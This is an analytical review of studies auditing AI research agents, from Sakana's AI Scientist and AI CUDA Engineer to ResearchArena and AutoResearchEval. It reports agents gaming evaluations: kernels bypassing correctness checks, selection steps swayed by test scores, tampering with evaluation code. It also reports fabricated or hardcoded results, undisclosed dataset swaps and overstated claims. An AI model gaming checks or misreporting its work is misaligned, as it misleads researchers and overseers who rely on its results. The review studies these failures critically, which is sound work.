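In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the same system on a problem of their own, asking it to make simple recommenders use less energy. Their template trained a recommender to predict viewers' star ratings of films, using a standard set of 100,000 ratings. The system used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

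The system proposed ten ideas, and the evaluators supplied two more as examples. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors that the system couldn't repair. Some of the seven that ran were more misleading than the failed ones, because a crash produces no false result.

One of the system's experiments tested a way to reduce the computation needed for cross-validation. In ordinary cross-validation, a researcher splits the data into, for example, ten parts and trains the program ten times, each time testing it on a different part. The average score estimates the program's accuracy. E-fold cross-validation uses fewer rounds. The system was supposed to try two, three, four and five rounds, but it used two throughout and never reran ordinary cross-validation as a baseline. The paper then presented e-fold cross-validation as superior. Beel and colleagues call this impossible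 because the method can save energy but can't perform better than the full procedure.

In another paper, the system claimed to have developed an energy-efficient algorithm. Its evidence was more accurate predictions and a fall in training time from 116 to 115 seconds, although the algorithm used more memory. It didn't discuss whether the one-second difference exceeded the normal variation between runs. Timing the unchanged program several times would have been a sufficient control, because other activity on a computer can easily change a run's time by 1%.

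The system's literature search made comparison with a current baseline unlikely. The system classified all twelve ideas as novel, including e-fold cross-validation, even though the database it searched contained papers using exactly that name. Classifying a method as novel removes the reason to look for an earlier version to compare it with. Only five of the 34 references in the seven papers dated from 2020 or later.

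Beel and colleagues also found wrong or invented numbers in four of the seven papers, and no confidence intervals or p-values in any. The system's own reviewer rejected all seven, often because they used a single small dataset, but it missed the faulty comparisons.

The finding about small code changes is less convincing. The template had 6,260 characters, and the system added an average of 529 (about 8%) in the first round of editing, then 118, 83, 66 and 21 in later rounds. In four of the seven successful experiments, the length of the code changed by no more than four characters after the first round. But these are net changes in length, so replacing a learning rate of 0.01 with 0.02 counts as zero, and a system could test a whole series of settings without affecting the count. The figures suggest that the system rarely added anything new, such as a control, after its first attempt, but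 they are of little use for judging how much it tuned existing settings.

Beel and colleagues tested the system on one topic, with one dataset, one template and one language model, which is now very old. They acknowledge the first three limits and note that the system would probably have used more datasets if the template had contained them. A bachelor's student with basic knowledge of machine learning built the template. The study is now mostly of historical interest as evidence about AI scientist systems in general, though it shows that a paper can look finished even if the baseline was never run.

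In *AI Scientist in Practice*, Papoyan repeated the exercise with the same version of GPT-4o and the same film ratings. Three of eight experiments (38%) failed, compared with 42% in the original, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few experiments. None of the five resulting papers included a statistical test. The replication isn't fully independent, because Papoyan was a student at Beel's university and Beel's research group hosts the paper.

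Papoyan's descriptions of each paper reveal some gaps in the comparisons. In one study, the system tried two penalties that push a recommender towards a simpler form. L1 regularisation saved time and memory and improved accuracy, while group lasso, a more advanced penalty, did badly. The system concluded that L1 was the more practical choice, but it gave no clear reason for the penalty strengths it had picked and no good explanation of group lasso's failure. Group lasso may be worse for this task, or the system may have set its strength badly, as in the invented mushroom comparison.

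### Speed-ups that outside users checked

The AI CUDA Engineer, which Sakana AI announced in February 2025, has a narrower task. It rewrites parts of neural networks as CUDA kernels, low-level programs that run directly on Nvidia's graphics processors, and tries to make them faster. The baseline is the time that PyTorch, a standard neural-network library, takes for the same operation. The task seems ideal for automated research because the result can be measured by timing the code.

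In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's on 186 of 250 tasks. The median speed-up was 1.52 times on those tasks and 1.34 times on all 250. On the project's web page, they claimed speed-ups of up to 381 times for certain operations.

Even these original results depended heavily on the baseline. PyTorch can run a program directly or compile it first, which often makes it faster. For complete networks, the median kernel was 1.29 times as fast as the direct version but only 0.92 times as fast as the compiled one. For simple operations, the compiled version was easier to beat. A strict comparison would use whichever version is faster on each task.

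Outsiders then examined the kernels. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, credits a Twitter user with finding that some of them had never passed a real test of correctness, and remarks that the system had "marked its own homework". Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, quotes Sakana's statement that a weakness in its evaluation code had let the system avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, and that the system could also exploit the benchmark's tasks in other ways. Sakana apologised and promised to revise the paper and the results. It had caught and discarded some early results of this kind before publication.

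A program that skips the work will finish sooner than one that does it, so its run time can't show whether it does the same work faster than the baseline.

Seven months later, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran a revised system on 200 of the tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, well above that of a rival model that other researchers had trained specifically to write kernels. When they removed the flawed tasks, the average fell to 1.49 times. This was a new run with newer models, so we can't use the results to work out what the original claims should have been, but they do show that most of the average gain came from the flawed tasks.

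Some of those tasks had inefficient PyTorch code as their baseline, so a kernel could beat it just by leaving out unnecessary steps. This is the same problem as the untuned baseline, but here people wrote it into the benchmark. In other tasks, a kernel could pass the test without doing the intended computation. The evaluation organisation METR had already counted about 40 problematic tasks. Lange and colleagues found false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, and a few of these are enough to distort an average. For example, if 49 kernels run 1.5 times as fast as the baseline and one appears to run 100 times as fast, the average speed-up is about 3.5 times.

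The system still achieved speed-ups of up to 2.5 times over PyTorch's direct version on a new benchmark that tests each kernel with different inputs and starting conditions.

### Evidence from newer models

The runs by Kirgis and colleagues, with Claude Opus 4.8, are the most informative 2026 evidence on baselines and controls. The Personas agent ran a fair comparison with a rival method and accepted the result, but only after a bad review. This is progress over GPT-4o, which had presented a method as superior without rerunning the baseline, but two shadow evaluations are too few to establish how common this behavior is.

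The second version of The AI Scientist has a tuning stage, replication runs and an ablation stage, which address several faults of the first version. These steps don't guarantee that the baseline is tuned as much as the new method, because the system keeps refining the new method after the tuning stage ends.

Ding and colleagues list weak baselines as one reason a finished paper may not contain a discovery, but their survey doesn't measure how often this happens. They recorded seven features of each system, including its level of autonomy, the artifacts its developers released and whether they disclosed how they selected results, but none of the seven concerns baseline tuning. The trace log would normally show how many settings a system tried for each method, but most of the surveyed systems release neither traces nor seeds.

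Developers still tend to judge new systems by their papers as a whole. In *ReasFlow*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) present a system for applied mathematics that wrote five papers on subjects such as training a model across many computers. They gave competing research systems the same initial prompts. An AI reviewer scored every paper against a list of criteria, and ReasFlow came first. The identical prompts make the comparison fairer, but the competing systems were still at a disadvantage because, as He and colleagues write, existing research systems weren't designed for theoretical work.

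Several of ReasFlow's claims are theorems, for example that an algorithm needs fewer steps than earlier ones to reach a given accuracy. If the proof is correct, such a claim doesn't depend on how the older algorithm was tuned, but the results of the accompanying experiments do. A high score from a reviewing model is weak evidence that this tuning was fair. A stronger test would be to give every baseline in a batch of papers from current systems as many tuning trials as the new method had, and count how many of the gains remain. Neither Ding and colleagues nor Kirgis and colleagues attempted this.

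## Choosing datasets, metrics and which result to report

An AI scientist system can tune its own method and a competing one equally and still make its own look better, because it also chooses the datasets, the metric and which results to report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested these choices separately in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2. Both systems are open source, so the researchers could stop them partway, read their logs and feed altered results into their selection steps. They kept each system's default language models, except that v2 used OpenAI's o3-mini to write code because Anthropic had retired the default, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

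### A task that no model has seen before

A high score on a familiar dataset might come from memory, since language models have read much of the web, including published test answers. A system might also pick a dataset because it is famous rather than because it is easy. Luo and colleagues therefore invented a task called symbolic pattern reasoning. Each item is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule sorts the rows into "accept" and "reject".

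A rule combines several conditions, all of which must hold. A condition can concern how many times a shape appears, which colour is at a certain position, whether a count is odd or even, or which of two shapes appears first. For example, a rule might accept a row only if it has exactly three triangles, its fourth symbol is red and its number of squares is even. The system has to write a program that learns the rule from rows labelled "accept" or "reject".

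Because the rules and the data were new, no model could have seen the answers or a recommended method during training. Luo and colleagues also knew how hard each dataset was and what score a perfect program would get, which researchers rarely know for natural data. The setup is somewhat less realistic, because in ordinary research a system would recognise most of the available datasets, and their fame might affect its choices more than anything Luo and colleagues varied.

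### Twenty datasets, four to choose

For the first test, Luo and colleagues built twenty datasets of increasing difficulty. Each was harder than the one before in exactly one way, with either a more complex rule, more kinds of symbol or longer rows. All had 2,000 training items, 500 validation items and 1,000 test items. The datasets had random five-letter names, and their order changed with every run. The system had to pick four datasets for its study. Each name was listed with an invented "state of the art" score, which was high for the easy datasets and low for the hard ones. A second version of the test left these scores out.

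The researchers ran each version 1,000 times per system and stopped each run once the system had made its choice. Many of v2's research ideas named no datasets; 350 named datasets when the scores were visible, and 308 did when they were not.

| Difficulty of the datasets v2 chose | Earlier scores shown | Earlier scores hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest fifth | 47.1% | 18.0% |
| Moderate | 16.4% | 17.9% |
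| Standard | 11.5% | 22.6% |
| Hard | 9.0% | 18.2% |
| Hardest fifth | 15.9% | 23.3% |

With the scores hidden, v2 had no information about difficulty, so an even spread is to be expected. The shift towards easy datasets when the scores were shown is far too large to be chance.

Its cause is less certain, because the prompt asked the system to explain how the datasets "align with your algorithm's strengths", which comes close to asking for a favourable choice. The version without scores doesn't rule out the wording as the cause, since v2 had no scores there to show which datasets were favourable. Keeping the scores and dropping the phrase would have been a useful control. But the prompt also asked for an algorithm that works across many levels of complexity, and a study that relies on the easiest datasets can't show that.

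An easy dataset raises the new method's score, but it also limits how far the method can improve on earlier work. If the earlier best is 97%, the method can gain 3 points at most, so an easy dataset isn't an obvious choice for making it look good by comparison. Perhaps v2 treated a high earlier score as a sign of a good dataset.

Agent Laboratory usually took the first four datasets on the list, regardless of difficulty. It did so in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it selected any datasets, and the share was similar (79.6%) when the scores were hidden. A random choice would almost never produce this result, because 20 datasets allow 4,845 different sets of four. Luo and colleagues had shuffled the list, so taking the first four didn't favour easy datasets here. In ordinary use, a person or a search engine sets the order, and Agent Laboratory's selections would probably reflect any bias in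 it.

### Scores above the possible maximum

The second test checked for data leakage, where a system uses test items while developing its program. Luo and colleagues made one larger dataset, with 10,000 test items, and flipped 20% or 30% of the labels without telling the system. They flipped labels throughout the data in half of the runs, and only in the validation and test sets in the other half. If 30% of the test labels are wrong, a program that has perfectly learned the rule will match only 70% of them, so a higher score means that something has gone wrong.

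In one Agent Laboratory run where nothing went wrong, the program trained on clean labels and got 99.6% of them right. In the validation and test sets, 20% of the labels were flipped, which limited accuracy to 80%. The program scored 79.8% on both.

Each system completed twenty runs. Agent Laboratory exceeded the maximum once, with 71% where 70% was possible, and v2 did so five times:

| v2 run | Highest possible accuracy | Accuracy v2 reported |
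|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 80.3% |
| 7 | 80% | 100% |
| 8 | 80% | 100% |
| 11 | 70% | 97.5% |
| 13 | 70% | 100% |

Luo and colleagues found that the systems had used only part of the dataset or made up a new one, and found no training on test data behind these scores. Using a subset is enough to explain a small excess such as 71%, because the share of flipped labels among 1,000 items would vary by about 1.4 points. A score of 100% is much more misleading. The system got it on a synthetic dataset without flipped labels, which is an easier test, yet compared it with a baseline of 70% or 80% for the original data.

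Agent Laboratory did not mention the change in either of its papers with such data, and v2 sometimes left it out too. According to Undark, the systems seemingly claimed in some of these papers to have used the original dataset. Agent Laboratory's second case was a run with synthetic data that scored 66%. Because this was below the maximum, the score did not signal a problem. The reason recorded in the log was to make training or prototyping faster. This shortcut is sensible at the start of a project, but the system was wrong to keep it for the final experiment and leave it out of the paper.

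The finding of no leakage doesn't rule out occasional or small leaks. A system that leaked test data in one run out of ten would still get through twenty runs without a leak 12% of the time. The maximum also reveals only large leaks. Seven of Agent Laboratory's programs scored between 49.8% and 53.6%, hardly better than guessing, and a leak that raised one of them to 65% would have gone unnoticed. In the talk *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, Kasirzadeh (2025) said that the systems do peek at test data during training, but the paper's results don't support this.

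Newer agents can misuse data they have access to. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a study by Atinafu and Cohen in which agents leaked held-out data or tampered with the evaluation code when they had the opportunity. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the validation score "at all costs". The agents often trained on those examples. At 38 of 102 points where the validation score reached a new best, it was more than 10% better than the score on data the agent couldn't access. The instruction was extreme, so this is weak evidence of what the agents do when someone just asks for a good model.

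### Two metrics with equal claims

For the third test, Luo and colleagues needed two metrics that suit the task equally well, so that a system would have no honest reason to prefer either. They invented both. Shape-weighted accuracy gives each row a weight equal to the number of different shapes in it:

shape-weighted accuracy = total weight of the rows the program gets right / total weight of all rows.

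Suppose three rows contain four, two and one distinct shapes, and the program gets only the first row right. Its plain accuracy is 1/3, or 33%, but its shape-weighted accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. Colour-weighted accuracy works the same way but uses colours instead.

They then made the metrics disagree by flipping 30% of the test labels among the rows with all four shapes, or among those with all four colours. A simple baseline program they built scored 68.0% by shape and 71.5% by colour in the first case, and 66.6% by shape and 61.6% by colour in the second. Reporting only the higher score would therefore gain 3.5 to 5 points. They also varied which metric the prompt named first, and ran each combination ten times.

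| Named first | Kinder metric | Agent Laboratory reported | v2 reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Colour | Shape only, 10 runs | Both 5, shape only 2, neither 3 |
| Shape | Shape | Shape only, 10 runs | Both 4, neither 6 |
| Colour | Colour | Both, 10 runs | Both 6, neither 4 |
| Colour | Shape | Both 7, shape only 3 | Both 7, neither 3 |

In all ten runs in the first row, Agent Laboratory reported only the metric with the worse score, which it would not have done if it were picking the more flattering result. Its logs show that it chose the shape metric while planning, before it had any results. The three runs in the last row fit a preference for the metric with the better score, but with ten runs per row, a difference of three to none can easily be chance.

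In 16 of its 40 runs, v2 reported neither metric and used something else, such as its training loss or a metric of its own. The prompt's request for "metrics like" the two left some room for this, although a later instruction required results on the metrics provided. Readers of these papers couldn't compare the results with the baseline, which Luo and colleagues had stated in the original metrics.

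They found arbitrary choices but no deliberate misuse. Arbitrary choices don't push results upwards on average, but they can still mislead, because a reader who sees one metric will assume somebody chose it for a reason.

### Exchanging the test scores

In both systems, a language model picks the candidate experiment to build on or report. In their last test, which produced the most serious result, Luo and colleagues checked whether test-set scores influence this choice. The choice should be based on the validation set instead.

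The researchers had the systems carry out complete projects and took five candidates from the logs of each, whose test scores ranked in the same order as their training and validation scores. They gave the five to the system's own selection step. Then they reversed the order of the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and changed nothing else. With twenty projects and ten repetitions, each system made 200 choices under each condition.

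| Rank by training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | v2, original | v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

A selection step that ignored the test scores would choose the same way under both conditions, while one that used only the test scores would have picked v2's worst candidate about 82% of the time after the reversal. The actual figure for v2 was 49%, which is closer to the second case. Agent Laboratory changed its choices less, perhaps because its model grades each candidate separately for how faithfully it carries out the plan, while v2's compares all five at once. Even so, the test score should not have affected a grade for faithfulness to the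 plan.

The reversed candidates do badly on their training data and very well on new data. Real logs seldom show this pattern, and a program that produces it almost certainly contains a bug. When all the scores agree, the system makes the same choice whichever score it follows. The experiment therefore shows that test scores affect the choice, but not how many ordinary papers would have reported a different result without them. Still, v2 picked the reversed candidate half the time, even though its odd scores were a good reason to reject it.

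### How much the best score overstates

No one has to lie for post-hoc selection to inflate a result. Suppose the mushroom researcher has twenty new programs, each with a true accuracy of exactly 80%, and tests them all on 1,000 photographs. The standard error of each score is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126, or 1.26 points.

Some programs will be lucky with these photographs and others unlucky. If their errors are independent, the best of twenty lands on average 1.87 standard errors above the truth:

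1.87 × 1.26 ≈ 2.4 points.

A researcher tests twenty programs and reports the best test score, 82.4%, but on new photographs the winning program will get about 80%. A single program has a 6% chance of scoring above 82% on the test set, but the chance that at least one of the twenty does so is 69%. If she had chosen the program by validation score and then used the test set once, her reported score would have been right on average. The winner's validation score would be inflated instead, but she wouldn't need to publish it.

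The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates and shrinks with the square root of the number of test items. For programs that are 80% accurate, it comes to this many points:

| Test items | Best of 5 | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

These figures are too high for most real searches, because all the programs face the same photographs. If the photographs happen to be easy, all twenty scores rise together. That shared luck doesn't depend on which program she picks, and it cancels out when she compares the winner with a baseline on the same test set. Her choice can exploit only the luck that differs from program to program. If the errors of any two programs have a correlation of ρ, the overstatement becomes

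1.87 × 1.26 × √(1 − ρ) points.

Two unrelated programs with 80% accuracy would differ on 32% of the photographs, with one right and the other wrong. Programs that share most of their code might differ on only 8%, a correlation of 0.75, which halves the overstatement to 1.2 points. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) found that image-classification models make highly similar predictions. They showed in theory and by experiment that, because of this similarity, a shared test set can be reused more times before its scores become misleading.

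By this estimate, choosing the luckiest of five candidates on Luo and colleagues' 10,000 test items adds at most about half a point to the score. A candidate that scores well because of a fault is a greater danger. A larger test set does not protect against a bug in the scoring code, or against a branch of the search that has replaced the noisy dataset with a clean synthetic one. Such a branch can score 100% where 70% is the maximum, and a system that selects by test score will tend to keep it. Luo and colleagues suspect that something like this caused v2's impossible scores, since its internal feedback seems to favour quick solutions that score well.

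### Inflation in newer systems, and ways to prevent it

Luo and colleagues tested only two systems, both running 2025 models, and warn against extending the results to other systems. Several 2026 studies measure the same kind of selection in newer agents, but none repeats the test-score swap.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of questions. This process is simpler than a whole research project, but it includes the same step of keeping the best score. After twenty rounds of four rewrites each, they compared the final score on those questions with the score on 600 others. The final score overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 points when 16 questions were used to choose rewrites, and by 1 to 5 points when 256 were used.

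Those runs used small, older Qwen models, but the problem also appeared with newer ones. Hu and Tang gave GEPA, a published program for improving prompts, a good starting point and 16 validation questions. GEPA measured a gain of 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

Bertran and colleagues found hardly any inflation. Their Claude agents developed models for eight machine learning tasks, sometimes over several hundred attempts, and the validation scores stayed close to scores on data the agents never saw. The two studies can be reconciled, because Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 validation examples per task and kept them out of the agents' reach. With 5,000 examples, the best of twenty independent programs would overstate its accuracy by only about 1 point, whereas with 16, the standard error of a single score is 10 points.

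They also tried giving the agent less to exploit. Instead of a score, it learned only whether its latest model had beaten the best one so far. The agents did as well as before on all eight tasks, and in the five classification tasks the validation score differed from the score on unseen data by no more than 1.9 points. Such sparse feedback also allows a guarantee. If N different histories of "better" and "not better" could have led to the current best model, then with probability 1 − δ its validation score on n items is wrong by at most

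√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n).

An agent with fifty attempts could reach its seventh improvement through about 14 million different histories. The guarantee depends on this number, N, only through its logarithm, so with 5,000 items it widens from 2.4 points for the first model to only about 4.7.

The most direct remedy for post-hoc selection is to keep the test set away from the system until it has chosen. Schmidgall and colleagues did this when they tried Agent Laboratory's code-writing component on prediction contests. The component selected programs by their score on a fifth of the training data, and the real test set was used only at the end. *MARS* (2026), which describes a newer research agent, hides the test set throughout and makes the agent split off its own validation data.

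Hiding the test set lowers an agent's benchmark results. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments by Toledo and colleagues in which choosing the final entry from the same set of programs by test score instead of validation score raised an agent's medal rate in benchmark contests by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that gain would be luck, and some would come from correcting poor choices based on validation scores, so a developer who selects by test score can't tell how much of the gain is real.

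If a system has already used its test set to make choices, fresh data can still correct the result it reports. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 new questions, which removed the average bias, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. The new questions didn't help the loop find better instructions, and neither did the stricter rules they tested for accepting a rewrite.

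In fields that rely on significance tests, the counterpart of picking the best test score is p-hacking, which means running several defensible analyses and reporting one with p < 0.05. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) had agents reanalyse samples of Card and Krueger's data on minimum wages and employment. Their reported p-values bunched just below 0.05, mostly because the agents had searched through alternative specifications, including different measures of employment. How selective the agents were depended on the model and the context.

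Other agents showed no clear sign of p-hacking, even under instructions that encouraged it. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) tested two coding agents that were told to look among defensible analyses for the one that best matched a hypothesis. The share of estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, but the study couldn't distinguish these differences from chance. The first agent did become more willing to declare the hypothesis confirmed, so the bias appeared in how it interpreted its estimates. Before the shadow evaluations, seven of the eleven people Kirgis and colleagues asked predicted p-hacking or cherry-picked results, but the agents dropped their marketable claims instead.

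*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) cites Luo and colleagues as evidence that AI systems p-hack frequently and without human direction. Luo and colleagues' experiment with reversed scores supports the claim that this happens without human direction, but it can't show how often. The paper itself addresses studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, where a researcher can rerun an existing model until the result suits her. It proposes that she commit to her analysis before the next model comes out and then run it on that model.

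Reading the finished paper won't reliably reveal this kind of search. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents personas with different prior beliefs, and they explored different sets of analyses, yet many of their reports passed a methodological review. Luo and colleagues found that an automated auditor caught far more faults when it had the logs and code than when it had the paper alone. According to Ding and colleagues, the steps that current systems most often omit include registering the main comparison in advance and disclosing every test attempted. If the mushroom paper had listed every test, a reader would know that 82.4% was the best of twenty scores and could subtract the 2.4 points.

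## Whether the paper matches what was run

A list of every test helps a reader only if the numbers in the paper match the code's output. The language model that writes the paper can include a number that isn't in any output file.

### From the output file to the sentence

In the mushroom study, a script trains the program, counts its correct answers on the test photographs and saves "accuracy: 0.85" in a results file. It also saves a training log and a file of settings, such as the learning rate and the seed. An agent reads these files, or its own notes on them, and types 85% into a table. Then it writes a sentence about the table for the results section and a shorter one for the abstract. The agent can make a mistake or invent something at any of these steps, and the paper will look just as finished. A script that fills in the tables from the results file would reduce the risk, but the agent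 would still have to describe the result in words.

A paper can depart from the study behind it in three main ways:

| Failure | In the mushroom study | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Results that don't match the outputs | The results file contains 85%, the paper 87% | Compare the numbers with the files, and read the code that wrote the files |
| Plan mismatch | The plan includes the colour-duplicate control, but no code for it exists | Compare the plan with the code and the paper |
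| Overstated conclusion | Every number is right, but the paper concludes that grey copies help image recognition in general | Ask whether the experiment could support the claim |

If an agent drops a planned control and discloses this, its account is honest but its evidence is weaker. If the agent writes as though it ran the control, the paper also contains an invented result. Overstated conclusions are the hardest to detect automatically, because every number in the paper may match the files.

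### An early count

For *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected 201 research tasks from workshops at three leading machine learning conferences and tested language models on each stage of the work. For the experiments, they hand-picked ten tasks and gave them to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They report that coding agents frequently produced fabricated or invalidated results, giving 80% of cases as an example.

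The percentage is very rough because there were so few tasks. Eight cases out of ten would be compatible with a true rate from about 49% to 94%. The percentage also combines results that an agent made up with results that were invalid for other reasons.

Chen and colleagues found that the agents tended to produce such results after their code had failed to run. A crash leaves the paper without a number it would normally report, and a language model can easily make up a plausible one. The first AI Scientist did something similar when its instructions called for ablations it hadn't run.

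### 117 papers and their files

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger audit with newer agents. Their framework, ResearchArena, gives a general coding agent a topic and a short set of written guidelines. The agent then chooses its own research idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. They tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code with K2.5. Each agent made three attempts at each of 13 computer-science topics, from compilers to computer vision. The resulting 117 papers, 39 per agent, cost about $9 each.

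The guidelines required every number in the paper to match the saved results exactly. Each experiment had its own folder for code, results and logs, and an agent that couldn't run a planned step had to leave a note explaining why.

Two of the researchers together went through each paper, its code, its output files and several AI reviews. They focused on integrity because anyone with the files can check whether a number matches them, whereas people disagree about novelty.

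| | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper doesn't match the code or outputs | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Paper has false or faulty references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 41.0% | 25.6% | 82.1% |
| Plan mismatch | 20.5% | 17.9% | 33.3% |
| Experiments planned per study | 5.7 | 10.6 | 13.2 |
| Total time per study | 6.8 hours | 13.0 hours | 4.1 hours |

Zhang and colleagues label the first two rows "fabricated results", which is stronger than their definitions justify. The first row includes any paper in which a reported number differs from the output files, a setting differs from the one in the code, or a described component is missing from the code. A wrong learning rate in the text may be a typing error with no effect on the results. The row for references includes real publications cited with incorrect details.

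Of the 39 papers per agent, 2 from Codex, 12 from Claude Code and 30 from Kimi Code had a mismatch. The 95% intervals for the mismatch rate are about 1% to 17% for Codex, 19% to 46% for Claude Code and 62% to 87% for Kimi Code. The order of the three agents is therefore fairly secure. Kimi Code's rate is fifteen times Codex's, but that ratio depends on two Codex papers and could plausibly be anything from five to fifty.

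The worst case they describe is a Kimi Code paper on DU-VPT, a method for adapting an image-recognition model to new conditions during use. The code contained the benchmark results as fixed constants. For each supposed run, it saved random numbers close to those constants as measurements, so no model had produced the measurements. The paper also presented analyses of how much the model forgets and how well it diagnoses a change in its data, but the files contained no code or logs for either.

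A mushroom script written this way would set the accuracy to 87%, add a little noise for each of five seeds and save the five values. The paper's table would match the results file and the spread between seeds would look natural, so someone who compared only the table and the file would find nothing wrong. They would have to read the code to see that the program never processed any photographs.

In a milder case, Claude Code wrote a paper on how compilers optimise programs and claimed to have tested 87 benchmark programs, but its files supported only 20. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents may inflate their claims when the experiments are weak. The agent could also have copied an intended number into the paper and never corrected it. Either way, the paper misleads readers about the evidence, as did the undisclosed subsets that Luo and colleagues found in older systems.

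### Small studies and missing experiments

Codex reported its work most faithfully but often did less work. Empirical studies made up 87% of its papers, and it called many of them pilots or feasibility studies. None of its papers introduced a new benchmark. One paper tested an idea on just one image-recognition model and one dataset of small images, CIFAR-10. The comparison was controlled, but Zhang and colleagues judged it too narrow to support a broad conclusion.

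Their category of underpowered experiments covers more than low statistical power. It includes papers that use one small dataset where the field expects several, one model size where it expects a range, or one seed for a comparison that depends on chance. It also includes any paper that presents itself as a pilot with limited evidence, so an agent that openly describes its small studies this way gets a higher rate of underpowered experiments.

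The guidelines may have contributed too. They called for the same fixed random seed for the new method and every baseline, and didn't require repeats with other seeds, so an agent could follow them and end up in the underpowered category. But every agent had the same guidelines, so they can't explain why Kimi Code's rate was three times Claude Code's.

In 24% of the papers, the researchers found plan mismatches, where the agent had left a planned baseline out of the code or never run a planned ablation. The agents knew their hardware and time limits when they made these plans. Kimi Code planned the most experiments and spent the least time on them. Its total time came to 19 minutes per planned experiment, compared with 72 for Codex and 74 for Claude Code. Kimi Code didn't use all of its computing budget, so a shortage of time probably wasn't the main reason for its missing experiments.

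All three agents produced underpowered studies more often on the eight topics that needed a graphics processor than on the other five. For Claude Code, the rates were 33% and 13%. To test whether slow hardware was the cause, Zhang and colleagues had Codex repeat those eight topics on Nvidia's much faster H100 processors, again with three attempts each. AI reviewers with access to the files gave the new papers an average of 4.26 out of 10, slightly below the 4.5 for the originals.

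The researchers conclude that the bottleneck is the agent's ability to design experiments, not computing power. The result suggests that a faster processor alone won't improve Codex's papers. But Codex planned the smallest studies of the three agents, so it had the least use for more computing power. The comparison also covers only review scores, which might not have changed much even if the share of underpowered studies did. It isn't clear how much faster the hardware was, because the description of the set-up lists one H100 and the results list eight.

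Zhang and colleagues judge that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top venue. AI reviewers with access to the files gave the highest-rated paper an average of 6 out of 10, below the 8 required for acceptance. A Stanford reviewing tool that read only the finished papers rated Claude Code's about level with human conference submissions. Zhang and colleagues' verdict seems reasonable given the audit, although they knew agents had written every paper. They also didn't check any human papers against the code behind them, so we don't know how often a human paper would fail the same comparison.

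### Conclusions wider than the evidence

The ResearchArena audit has no separate rate for overstated conclusions, but *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers them in a study called AutoResearchEval. The study uses 100 tasks from published research in seven scientific fields. For each task, an agent receives the state of knowledge and an unresolved question, but not the original method or findings. In 30 of the tasks the agent has a score to improve, while in the other 70 it has no such score or any other signal of progress.

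Eight agents each attempted every task once, for a total of 800 runs. Six of the agents used the Claude Code framework with different models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.7-max. The other two were Codex with GPT-5-mini and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Experts first read complete runs and wrote down whatever went wrong, without a checklist, then grouped their observations into 45 patterns. Three experts used these patterns to label a sample of 50 runs, revising the definitions over five rounds until they agreed well with one another. Having experts read all 800 runs this closely would have cost too much, so Fei and colleagues used another agent, based on Claude Opus 5, as a judge. It had access to each run's logs, code, data and final report, and could repeat calculations that needed little compute. The judge wrote an analysis with evidence for every fault, and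 a second step matched each fault to one of the patterns.

On the 50 sample runs, the experts confirmed about 85% of the patterns the judge assigned, and the judge found about 81% of the patterns the experts had assigned. A language model given only the transcript, in a single call, found 64%.

| Failure | Stage where it appears | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finds a serious flaw in its work and doesn't fix it | Self-review | 82.5% |
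| It exaggerates its findings or conceals negative ones | Writing | 78.1% |
| It draws a conclusion that its method doesn't support | Analysis | 77.5% |
| Its code differs from the method it describes | Execution | 72.1% |
| It tests a method on that method's own output, or takes another shortcut | Execution | 69.0% |
| It chooses a metric that doesn't fit the question | Planning | 68.1% |
| It invents measurements, tables or charts | Analysis | 15.6% |

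The first six rows show the six most common patterns. Invented measurements rank 34th of 45. Crashes and other engineering faults account for only 7.9% of the labels, which is consistent with the good engineering in the shadow evaluations.

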